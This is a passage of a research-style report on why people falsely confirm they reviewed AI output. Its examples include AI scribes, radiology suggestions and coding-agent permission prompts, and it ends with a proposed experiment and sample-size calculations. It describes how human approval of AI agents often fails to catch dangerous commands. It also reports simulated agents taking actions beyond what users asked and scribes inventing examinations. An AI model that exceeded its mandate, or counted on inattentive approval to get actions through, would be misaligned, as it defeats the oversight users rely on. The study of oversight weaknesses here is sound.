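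Employers can create this kind of pressure. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with their tax records and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets put volume ahead of accuracy. In Poland, employment advisers could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had heavy workloads, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. When a review takes time and can't change the outcome, people have little reason to do it, and asking them to confirm that they did mostly encourages them to lie.

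The four reasons can overlap, and a caseworker's reason may change over the course of a day. Survey research on acquiescence mainly applies to loose readings and default agreement, because in both cases the user accepts the sentence as true without examining it properly. It applies less to users who haven't read the sentence, and so have no view about whether it is true, or to those who tick it believing it is false.

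### Why a mandatory tick can't reveal acquiescence

When users must tick the box to continue, the agreement rate among those who continue is 100 percent, whether they reviewed every recommendation or none. Some users may have given up instead of ticking, but people also abandon tasks because the phone rings or their shift ends.

The usual survey method doesn't help. Suppose a designer randomly gives half of the users the opposite sentence, "I have not reviewed this recommendation", and makes them tick that to continue. Even people who have done the review will have to tick it. The claim that they reviewed the recommendation then gets 100 percent endorsement in the positive-keyed version and 0 percent in the negative-keyed version. Under the symmetric model that Hill and Roberts used:

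estimated review rate = (100 + 0) / 2 = 50 percent

estimated bias = (100 − 0) / 2 = 50 points

These results would be the same whether people in the office reviewed every recommendation or none, because the gap comes entirely from the requirement to tick the box. To measure acquiescence, the designer would have to offer "yes" and "no" for both sentences and let users continue after either answer.

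### How much does a tick tell a manager?

An invented example shows how little a tick can be worth. A team of caseworkers receives 100 recommendations and reviews 60 of them. They tick the box for all 60, and also for 38 of the 40 they haven't reviewed. They leave the last two for the next day. Their manager sees 98 ticks, and 60 of these are true:

probability of review, given a tick = 60 / (60 + 38) = 61 percent

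If the manager already knew that the team reviews 60 percent of its recommendations, a tick would add only about one percentage point to the probability that a particular recommendation had been reviewed.

Now suppose the tool has a second option, "I have not reviewed this recommendation", which lets the caseworker go on to the next case without penalty. If the number of untrue ticks falls from 38 to 10, a tick becomes much more informative:

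| | True ticks | Untrue ticks | Probability of review, given a tick |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No honest alternative | 60 | 38 | 61% |
| Honest alternative | 60 | 10 | 86% |

What matters is how much more often people tick the box when they have done the review than when they haven't. In odds form:

odds of review after seeing a tick = odds before × (share of reviewed cases with a tick / share of unreviewed cases with a tick)

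Before seeing a tick, the odds that a case was reviewed are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Without the honest alternative, people tick the box for 100 percent of reviewed cases and 95 percent of unreviewed ones, so a tick multiplies the odds by only 1.05. With the alternative, they tick it for 25 percent of unreviewed cases, so a tick multiplies the odds by 4.

Even the better version can mislead a manager if reviews are rare. If the team reviewed only 20 of the 100 recommendations but ticked the box for the same shares of reviewed and unreviewed cases as before, the version without the alternative would produce 20 true ticks and 76 untrue ones, so 21 percent of the ticks would be true. With the alternative, there would be 20 of each, so half of the ticked recommendations would still be unreviewed.

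The example also assumes that nobody who has done a review chooses the honest alternative. Some caseworkers might, if they doubt their review was thorough enough. If this happened in 6 of the 60 reviewed cases, there would be 54 true ticks and 10 untrue ones, and the probability that a ticked case had been reviewed would fall from 86 to 84 percent. This loss is small compared with the benefit of knowing which cases still need attention. With the alternative, caseworkers openly mark or leave unticked 30 of the 40 unreviewed cases, instead of 2.

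If a real office saw untrue ticks fall from 38 to 10, it couldn't conclude that acquiescence had caused the 28 that disappeared. Caseworkers who had knowingly ticked a false sentence would be especially likely to switch, because they could now tell the truth and keep working. The remaining 10 might come from people who didn't read the options, thought a glance counted as a review, agreed by default or were still afraid to admit that they hadn't reviewed the recommendation.

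## What do people do when they must confirm that they have read or checked something?

Websites have long required people to accept terms and conditions, so researchers can compare what people accept with what they read. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) did this with NameDrop, a social network they had made up. Of the 543 people who went through sign-up, 74 percent skipped the privacy policy by choosing "quick join", yet 97 percent accepted it.

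At a normal reading speed, the privacy policy would have taken about half an hour to read and the terms of service about a quarter of an hour. People who didn't skip the privacy policy spent an average of 73 seconds on it, and participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service. A few people could still have read carefully, but even if everyone else had spent no time on the terms, only about one participant in eighteen could have read them in full, because any more would have pushed the average above 51 seconds.

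The terms also contained clauses that should have stopped anyone who read them. According to UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* (2016), hundreds of university students agreed to give up their first-born child and to share their data with the National Security Agency. Some may have noticed the clause about children and taken it for a joke. The clause about data is harder to mistake for one, and the reading times suggest that most people saw neither.

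Default agreement isn't needed to explain this. Reading both documents would have taken about 45 minutes, and participants couldn't have negotiated a clause they objected to. Some may have thought that the study required them to join. Others presumably trusted, wrongly in this case, that the terms would resemble those of networks they had already joined without trouble.

People who click "I agree" are committing to the terms more than reporting that they have read them, so they can click sincerely without reading. Clicking without reading is a false statement only if the button also says "I have read".

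Real shoppers read even less than the NameDrop participants. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. In a 2009 version of the paper, Bakos and colleagues say they were testing a theory from law and economics that a minority of careful buyers is enough to keep sellers' terms fair.

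One advantage of browsing records is that nobody in the study was trying to please a researcher. But the records show only whether people opened the license, not what they later clicked, and many visitors never bought anything. They are therefore better evidence of how rarely people read terms than of how often people falsely confirm that they have.

Making license terms easier to find does little to get people to read them. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?* examined a proposal by the American Law Institute, an organization that drafts model legal principles, to make software sellers disclose their terms more fully. It tracked visits by 47,399 households to 81 online software retailers and found that the extra disclosure made people about 0.36 percent more likely to view a license. Even if this means 0.36 percentage points, fewer than four more shoppers per thousand would view one.

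### Confirmations that prevented mistakes

Some confirmations do change what people do. Hospital software can easily lead to a drug or test being ordered for the wrong patient. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) tested whether a confirmation could prevent this. The study randomly assigned 4,028 doctors and other providers to three groups and examined 901,776 ordering sessions between December 2010 and June 2011.

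One group of providers saw no prompt. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a second group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to verify the patient's identity. A third group had to type in the patient's initials, gender and age before they could open the order screen.

Adelman and colleagues searched the records for orders that a provider withdrew within ten minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next ten. They checked 223 of these events and found that 170 were real mistakes. From this search, they estimated that four hospitals had 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, far more than hospitals had known about. The estimate from voluntary reports had been nine a year for an average hospital.

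| Group | Odds of a withdrawn and reordered order, compared with no prompt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single click | 0.84 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Retyping the patient's details | 0.60 | 0.50–0.71 |

Columbia University gives a rate of 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 for the earlier period. If the odds in the table apply to a hospital with that rate, the single click would reduce it to about 49 and retyping to about 35.

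So even a mandatory click can be useful. Adelman and colleagues could tell this only because they had a measure of mistakes separate from the clicks, and a group without the prompt to compare.

The prompt may have helped because it displayed the patient's name, gender and age, rather than because it required a click. A doctor expecting a 70-year-old man might have noticed a young woman's details without having to click. Retyping may have worked better because it forces people to process those details, or because someone with the wrong patient in mind types the wrong initials. The measure misses mistakes that nobody noticed within ten minutes, so the trial doesn't show how the prompts affected those.

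Two studies in emergency departments also found fewer mistakes after hospitals introduced a confirmation. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a prompt in the Bronx that made clinicians type the patient's initials and year of birth. Near-miss orders for the wrong patient fell by 35 percent over eight weeks. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, summarizes a study of five emergency departments in New York City, where prescribers had to wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per thousand. Both studies compared orders before and after the confirmation was introduced, so other changes during those months may have contributed.

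The delay also took up 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error prevented. Since the prompt prevented 0.6 errors per thousand orders, or one in about 1,700, this works out at roughly three seconds per order. That is enough time to look at a name, but it would not be enough to review an AI tool's recommendation about a patient's treatment.

These prompts differ from "I have reviewed this recommendation" because they concern a fact that is on the screen when the clinician answers. A clinician who hasn't checked the patient's identity can do so before answering, and the software can compare typed initials with the record.

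No experiment appears to have tested how the wording of a confirmation affects answers by giving people opposite versions and letting them continue after either answer. Adelman and colleagues randomized whether providers had to confirm something and what they had to do to confirm it, but the groups performed different tasks, so we can't estimate the effect of wording from their trial. So there is no figure for confirmations to compare with the gaps of roughly 5 to 12 points that survey researchers find between opposite versions of a question.

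### Signing notes that AI has drafted

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the note, which the clinician should check, correct and sign. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied a two-month pilot in California in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 of them. In those notes, physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9 percent) unedited.

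Many of those 143 notes may not have needed any changes, so we can't assume that nobody read them. The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors and bias, and had no concerns about 68 percent of them. If both percentages applied to the same notes, physicians must have edited at least 53 percent of all notes despite finding nothing wrong with them. Much of their editing was presumably stylistic, so an edited note is weak evidence that someone checked the facts.

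The ratings probably make the drafts look better than they were, because physicians could report only the errors they noticed. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for errors more systematically. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and compared the 565 resulting notes with the transcripts. AI models proposed possible errors, and other runs of AI models tried to refute them. In 31.3 percent of the notes, at least one proposed error was not refuted. A physician among the authors confirmed 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician confirmed 12 of 12.

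Some of these errors would be obvious to the person signing the note. Two of the scribes produced notes describing physical examinations in telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. In one case, the clinician had said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Anyone who signed that note after conducting the call either hadn't read it closely or didn't think the mistake was worth correcting.

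If the physicians in California left the 143 notes unedited without looking at them, and their scribe made errors as often as the ones Fox and colleagues tested, about 45 of the notes would contain an error. If the physicians checked each note carefully and corrected every error, none would. Taylor and colleagues didn't compare the notes with recordings, so we don't know which estimate is closer to the truth.

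The estimate also depends on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues found that between 28 and 97 percent of sampled notes contained one, depending on how strictly they told the AI models to judge. At those rates, between 40 and 139 of the 143 unedited notes would contain an error. A manager who wants to know how often clinicians sign faulty notes therefore has to define an error first.

*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* examined 248 notes by 20 doctors. The doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero, although they did delete words from some notes. This fits Taylor and colleagues' finding that omissions were the most common error. But a doctor can add a missing detail without checking the sentences already there, so the additions don't show that anyone read the whole draft.

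Clinicians often add something of their own to AI-drafted notes. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) estimates that over 45 percent of notes from 30,000 patient encounters contain at least one "ungrounded" edit, meaning a change that the AI's source material doesn't support. A clinician who makes such a change is drawing on their own knowledge or other records rather than simply accepting the draft.

Clinicians also vary greatly in how much they edit. In the California pilot, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 percent for one physician to 69.3 percent for another. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how they edited AI drafts. Moderate editors (84.5 percent of the clinicians) left 5.5 percent of note sections unchanged, while heavy editors (13.5 percent) left 1.7 percent unchanged. These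 differences could reflect habit, but clinicians also differ in specialty and in how well the AI's style suits them.

Human review can remove most serious errors. *For the record*, a review of research on AI documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. However, misheard words are easier to catch than omissions, because a reader can see that a sentence makes no sense but has to remember the consultation to notice what is missing.

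### When clinicians can ignore the draft

Clinicians don't accept everything an AI tool gives them, especially if they can ignore it without consequences. A tool called MedAgentBrief emailed physicians a draft summary of each patient's hospital stay every night, and they could choose whether to use it. TechTarget reported that they used the drafts for 57 percent of 384 discharges over ten weeks.

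Many of these drafts were good enough to use. Stanford University (2026) reports that physicians rated 88 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm, 21 as having mild potential and one as likely to cause moderate harm. That one omitted that the patient had already finished a course of antibiotics, and independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk. A physician who approved most drafts unchanged might therefore have had good reason to trust the tool. But the physicians who gave feedback on 100 summaries found omissions in 25 percent and inaccuracies in 20 percent, so approving drafts without checking them would have let many smaller mistakes through.

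AI-drafted replies to patients are even less popular. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used the drafts 19.4 percent of the time. Usage rose from 12 to 20 percent after changes to the AI's instructions. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that few clinicians in other live pilots adopted the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them.

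The acceptance rate was much higher in a simulation with a different setup. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested g-AMIE, a system that interviewed actors playing patients and drafted a note and a message for each of them. An overseeing physician then reviewed the drafts and accepted the message, with or without edits, in 93.3 percent of scenarios.

The physicians may have approved so many messages because the messages were good. They also had few alternatives, and complained in interviews that they couldn't easily contact the patient or refer the case to someone else. They often edited the notes, but an independent panel found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, including diagnoses and treatment plans, after the edits. Many of the edits only shortened the text.

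The difference between 19 and 93 percent is evidence that clinicians don't generally approve whatever an AI drafts. If they did, they would use far more of the replies they are free to ignore. We can't use the difference to measure how much a missing alternative matters, because the tools, tasks and settings were all different.

### Catching suggestions that are wrong

Researchers can learn more by planting errors, since they then know what a careful person should have rejected. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one example in more detail, the experiment with 27 radiologists that the EDPS cites. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by a new AI product, then assigned a standard category themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

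| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could have chosen any other category when they went along with the suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were the most affected. It makes sense for people who are less sure of their own judgment to rely more on a second opinion, but these radiologists relied on it too much, since four in five of their ratings were wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment doesn't show how often radiologists would make such mistakes in practice, where a tool might be wrong much less often.

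Doctors are sometimes more skeptical of an AI than of a colleague. Breast screening programs often have two people read each mammogram, and *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined what happened when an AI did the first reading. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had done that reading as if a human had. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified.

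The AI still made the process less accurate overall. Final decisions were correct 80.8 percent of the time when the AI went first and 85.0 percent when a human did, because the AI flagged more healthy patients at the threshold the researchers had chosen. The second readers corrected many but not all of these mistakes.

Training doesn't fully protect clinicians from bad advice either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. In a randomly chosen half of the experiment, its suggestions contained deliberate errors. About 70 percent of the physicians consulted it, and those exposed to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

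None of these participants had to state that they had reviewed anything. The studies therefore don't measure how many people would falsely confirm a review, but they do show that a true confirmation may be weak evidence that the person judged correctly. A radiologist who examined a mammogram and was misled by the suggestion could honestly tick "I have reviewed this recommendation".

### Approving what an AI agent does

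Coding agents write software and run commands on a developer's computer, and many ask for permission before each step. These requests are more like an agree-style confirmation than editing a note is, because the user only has to accept or refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests.

This figure doesn't show whether people read the requests. Suppose an agent asks permission for 1,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user rejects 9 of the dangerous commands and 20 safe ones they don't want. A careless user rejects 30 commands without reading them, and all 30 are safe.

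| User | Safe commands approved (of 990) | Dangerous commands approved (of 10) | Approval rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Careful | 970 | 1 | 97.1% |
| Careless | 960 | 10 | 97.0% |

Two users can have almost identical approval rates even if one stopped nearly every dangerous command and the other stopped none. A high approval rate could come from default agreement, justified trust, time pressure or the lack of a convenient way to say no.

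Anthropic also tested whether people would catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it.

Justified trust can't fully explain this, because the command was dangerous and the testers could have refused it. However, they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they may have seen little reason to protect it. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was using the study to promote an automated check that replaces most permission requests.

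The testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after they had seen 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline. But if the position of the dangerous command wasn't random, the comparison might partly reflect differences between testers, since someone who clicks through requests quickly will reach the fiftieth sooner.

People refuse an AI agent when they have a reason to. Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 percent of its requests to run a command. A general habit of saying yes should raise approval of both, so it probably doesn't explain the difference by itself. Plans are probably worse than commands on average, and rejecting a plan gives the user a chance to change what the agent does next, so the comparison doesn't measure how carefully people read either.

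Many users would rather not answer permission requests at all. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. When users do approve a request, it may be more because they want to get on with their work than because they agree with the agent.

Non-programmers were better at spotting unwanted actions in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In a simulation, 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent that handled everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants had to approve every action. Others first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they chose whether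 the agent could always act, had to ask each time or could never act.

Participants who wrote rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. They let through 148 of the 245 unwanted actions they faced (60 percent) and had personally approved 133 of those. Participants who decided on each action separately let through about 40 percent.

Too many requests can't explain this difference, because the people who wrote rules received an average of 10.9 requests and the others received 18. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, so they looked less closely at the remaining requests. But the groups differed in several ways, and Yan doesn't attribute the result to any one of them. Some approvals may also have been sincere, since people can be happy to accept an action that goes beyond what they asked for.

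Yan's participants who were asked to approve each action blocked about 60 percent of the unwanted ones, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. One likely reason is that 7 of Yan's 18 actions were unwanted, whereas the testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. Yan's tasks were also easier for a layperson to understand than computer commands.

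### Checking without finding the mistake

Some people check an agent's work and still approve it because they miss the errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people inspected records of what an agent had done. With a standard display, which listed every step alongside summaries, they missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then designed a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate.

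In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how people go wrong by having 36 participants complete programming tasks with a coding agent while sensors recorded where they looked and how their bodies responded. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, and in others it contained a defect that automatic checks either caught or missed.

Participants easily noticed when a check failed, but they often missed defects that caused no visible failure, while feeling highly confident. Many had made some effort to evaluate the code, but some ran only generic checks, and others never ran a test that could have exposed the defect. For instance, a program that sorts dates might work on every example the user tries and still fail on February 29. Some participants saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

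If a participant had ticked "I have reviewed this code" after running a few tests, they would have been telling the truth as they saw it, not agreeing by default. A record of their clicks or of how long they looked at the screen might also have suggested a proper review. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish between feeling vigilant, behaving vigilantly and actually catching the mistake.

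In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, the team also heard from people who had knowingly skipped checks. One said they became "more mindless" when rushing, and several checked less when little was at stake. Another checked the AI's work at first but stopped after it kept doing well. This trust is justified to begin with, but may no longer be justified if the next task is harder. One person started checking again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

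## What do the explanations predict for confirmations in AI tools?

The explanations for acquiescence in surveys make different predictions about when users will tick "I have reviewed this recommendation" without having reviewed it. These predictions are inferences from survey research, not findings about confirmations.

If satisficing is the cause, users should be more likely to tick a statement that isn't true when cases are hard, when the workload is heavy, and late in a session. They would look for a reason to think the statement is true, remember glancing at the file, and tick the box without thinking further.

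If users tick untrue confirmations out of deference, they should do so more often when their employer presents the tool as expert, and trusting users should do so more often than suspicious ones. If response style is the cause, the same people should tick untrue confirmations from month to month, and rates should differ between countries even when people use the same tool under the same conditions.

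A simpler explanation is that users tick whatever lets them get on with their work. This isn't acquiescence, because the user knows that the sentence is false. This explanation predicts that users will tick more false sentences when an honest refusal takes time, regardless of the sentence's content. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people use AI answers, gives some support for the role of incentives by citing research in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking it was more worthwhile.

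In the table, "more" means more untrue claims of review, and "same" means that the explanation gives no reason to expect a change.

| Change | Satisficing | Deference | Response style | Plain incentive | Do the predictions diverge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | More | More, if the tool seems to know better | Same | More, because a review takes longer | Hardly |
| Heavier workload | More | Same | Same | More | Partly |
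| Later in the session, with no deadline | More | Same | Same | Same | Yes |
| Tool or employer presented as expert | Same | More | Same | Same | Yes |
| More trusting users | Unclear | More | Unclear | Same | Partly |
| Users who agreed readily in an earlier questionnaire | Unclear | Unclear | More | Same | Partly |
| A country where people acquiesce more | Same | More, if its norms favor deference | More | Same | Partly |
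| A "no" button that costs no time | Same | Same | Same | Far fewer | Yes |
| Opposite sentences, with "yes" and "no" equally quick | Gap between versions | Gap | Gap | No gap | Yes |

Workload is the hardest row to interpret, because a heavier workload can increase the number of untrue ticks without making users more willing to tick the box falsely. Suppose users tick the box for 95 percent of the cases they haven't reviewed. If they review 60 of 100 cases, they will make 38 untrue ticks, which is 95 percent of the remaining 40. If a heavier workload means they review only 40 cases, they will make 57.

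A "no" button that adds no time would help distinguish between two reasons users say "yes". Under a heavy workload, satisficing users should still say "yes" by default, while users who were ticking "yes" only to get to the next case should switch to "no".

### An experiment that could separate them

Suppose researchers recruit caseworkers to assess 30 closed benefits cases with an AI tool that recommends stopping or continuing each family's payments. The payslips, letters and other evidence are behind links, so the software records what each person opens. The researchers randomly assign each caseworker one of three formats, which appears whenever they accept a recommendation:

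- a single box, "I have reviewed this recommendation", which they must tick to continue
- a choice between "I checked the evidence" and "I am accepting this without checking"
- the question "Which records did you check?", followed by a list of the records and "none".

The last two formats let caseworkers continue immediately, whatever they answer.

The researchers also vary workload and authority. Half of the people using each format have two hours for the 30 cases, and the other half have 40 minutes. Within each of these groups, half read that a panel of senior specialists endorses the tool, and the rest read nothing about endorsements. Everyone should see the same figure for the tool's accuracy, because it is reasonable to check a more accurate tool less often.

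Comparing these three formats can show which one works best, but not whether acquiescence is the reason. The two-way choice differs from the single box both in its wording and in giving people an honest way to continue. To separate these effects, the researchers need two more groups who answer "yes" or "no" to a statement, where either answer lets them continue. One group's statement is "I checked the evidence", and the other's is "I am accepting this without checking".

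If more people claim a review in the first group than in the second, the difference measures default agreement. The wish to seem diligent can't easily explain the difference, because someone who wants to look good will claim a review in either group, by saying "yes" to the first sentence or "no" to the second. Neither sentence contains "not", which reduces the risk that people misread one of them.

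The researchers could test the response-style explanation by giving people a balanced personality questionnaire a month earlier to measure their tendency to agree. If acquiescence carries over from questionnaires to work, people who agreed more readily should falsely claim more often that they reviewed something. Finding that the same people make false claims week after week wouldn't be enough to show this, because they may just be less diligent.

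### What to measure

A claim of review is clearly false if the person never opened any of the evidence. The researchers should report these false claims as a share of all recommendations, not only of the unreviewed ones. Suppose people using the single box leave 40 of 100 recommendations unreviewed and claim to have reviewed 38 of those, while people answering the specific question leave 20 of 100 unreviewed and claim to have reviewed 19. The false-claim rate among unreviewed recommendations is 95 percent in both groups, but the specific question has halved the number of false claims by getting people to review more.

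Opening a file doesn't prove that someone considered it, so the logs should be used alongside other measures. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends checking how often reviewers reject or correct an AI's output, why they reject it and how long they spend. It warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, since reviewers may be changing correct output.

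To test whether the review catches errors, the researchers could change one recommendation so that it contradicts the payslip, then see whether the caseworker accepts it. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, suggests establishing the right answer independently, introducing a single known error, and comparing a neutral request with an explicit request to audit.

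The explicit request is useful because some errors are too hard to find. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people inspecting an agent's work missed small but important errors. If only half of the caseworkers who are told to look for an error find it, the researchers shouldn't assume that everyone who accepts it in the main experiment skipped the review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a more general version of this problem. A 2022 study by Green compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use computers, and concluded that people generally couldn't do what the policies required, a problem that no wording of a confirmation would fix.

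Each person should see only one planted error, because people who find one are likely to look harder for others. Its position should be random. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, a drop in the share of errors caught toward the end may have been due to careless people being more likely to see a late error. That can't happen if every caseworker handles 30 cases and the error is equally likely to be in any of them.

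The researchers should also decide beforehand which results would count against each explanation. For instance, finding that false claims are as common with the panel's endorsement as without it would count against deference to the panel, but not against deference to the employer who wrote the confirmation.

### How many people it would take

Suppose 90 percent of caseworkers accept the planted error with the single box, and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 85 percent with the two-way choice. Anthropic's testers failed to reject a dangerous command 86 percent of the time, so these rates are plausible. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

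n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.85:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 = about 680

Testing three formats would therefore take about 2,040 people. To compare every pair of formats while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, the researchers would need about 910 people per format.

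Researchers can also vary workload and authority without needing more people to compare formats, because each format contains the same mixture of conditions. But to find out whether workload changes the effect of the format, they have to measure the difference between formats at each of two workload levels, with half as many people at each level, and then compare the two differences. Detecting a 5-point change in the effect would take about four times the sample, or 2,720 people per format. With 680 per format, they could reliably detect only a change of about 10 points.

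The two yes/no groups also need to be larger, because percentages near 50 vary more by chance. If 70 percent of people say they did a review under one wording and 65 percent under the other, each group needs about 1,370 people to detect the difference. Attentive respondents in the better of the two online panels from 2025 showed a gap of about 5 points, so a smaller study could easily miss acquiescence of the size we would expect from surveys.

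It may seem easier to collect many answers from each person. The logs provide 30 answers per caseworker about whether they made a false claim, but answers from the same person tend to be alike. If each person gives m answers, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two answers from the same person, the number of answers needed per group is:

answers = 680 × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The table assumes a correlation of .2, which the researchers would have to check in a pilot.

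| Answers per person | Answers needed per group | People needed per group |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 680 | 680 |
| 5 | 1,224 | 245 |
| 20 | 3,264 | 164 |
| 100 | 14,144 | 142 |

Collecting 20 answers from each person instead of 1 reduces the number of people needed by about three quarters, but collecting 100 instead of 20 reduces it only slightly further. Even with unlimited answers from each person, the study would need about 136 people per group. A company that treated 14,000 ticks from 20 employees as independent could be very confident about a difference that came from a few unusual people.

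Finding enough caseworkers would be difficult. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people rely on AI advice, notes that researchers often use online crowd workers instead, who may not behave like people who would use the system at work. A study with only 100 caseworkers per format could still detect a large difference between formats, such as a fall in accepted errors from 90 percent to about 75.

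### What each redesign might cost

The two-way choice takes slightly longer to read than a single tick box, but its main risk is making it seem normal to accept without checking. Suppose the single box produces 60 reviews and 38 false claims of review per 100 cases, and the choice produces 50 reviews and 10 false claims. The records would be more accurate, but caseworkers would check fewer families' files. The employer would have to weigh the better records against the lost reviews, and could use the planted errors to see how many more mistakes get through.

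If the records show that many decisions go unchecked, an employer could reduce workloads. But if managers discipline caseworkers for admitting that they didn't check the evidence, caseworkers will soon claim that they did, and the second option will become useless.

The specific question takes longer to answer. At 10 seconds per case, a caseworker who handles 60 cases a day would spend 10 minutes a day on it. People may also give false specific answers, such as "payslip" when they never opened it. This could be worse than a false tick, because a manager or a court is more likely to believe that someone who named the payslip looked at it. So employers shouldn't treat detailed answers as proof unless they check some of them against the logs.

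When the logs already record which files people opened, it may be better to ask about something in the file, such as "What monthly income does the payslip show?" The recommendation must not contain the answer, or people can copy it from there. If the tool offers four answers, someone who hasn't looked will guess correctly a quarter of the time. When c is the share of people who know the answer and everyone else guesses at random:

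share correct = c + (1 − c) / 4

If 70 percent answer correctly, c is 60 percent. The other 10 percent guessed correctly, and their guesses will look like successful reviews in the employer's records.

A factual question might make people more careful, since *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that questions prompting people to reason about an AI's answer help them spot flawed claims. But caseworkers could also just copy the figure from the payslip and ignore everything else. To test this, the benefits experiment could adapt a design from *Is That Clear?*, which put one mistake in a part of the task that the AI's clarifying questions covered and another in a part they didn't. The single planted error could be in the payslip for a random half of the caseworkers, and in a record that the question doesn't mention for the rest. If the question helps people catch only errors in the payslip, the employer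 would need to change the question from case to case.

### Why not test it on simulated users?

Language models have their own biases when answering yes/no questions, so using them in place of caseworkers to measure acquiescence would be a mistake, even when a study needs so many caseworkers that recruiting them is difficult.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five older models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-4o) on classifying legal texts in English, German and Polish. Some prompts asked the models to choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void", and others asked whether the first label was right. In English, all five models chose the first label less often when choosing it meant answering "yes". GPT-4o, for instance, chose it 63 percent of the time when the prompt listed both labels, but said "yes" to it only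 37 percent of the time. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and concluded that in English the models leaned toward the word "no", whether it meant agreeing or disagreeing.

Braun's prompts and counts make this conclusion less certain. The two-label prompts always listed the same label first, so the models may have chosen it partly for its position. Braun also asked the models whether they agreed with a classification and, separately, whether they disagreed with it. The percentages of "yes" to these two questions should add up to 100 if a model answers consistently, and to less if it leans toward "no". In English, they added up to 98 for GPT-4o and to between 120 and 130 for the other four models. Survey researchers usually compare answers to opposite versions of a question, and by that method those four models leaned toward "yes".

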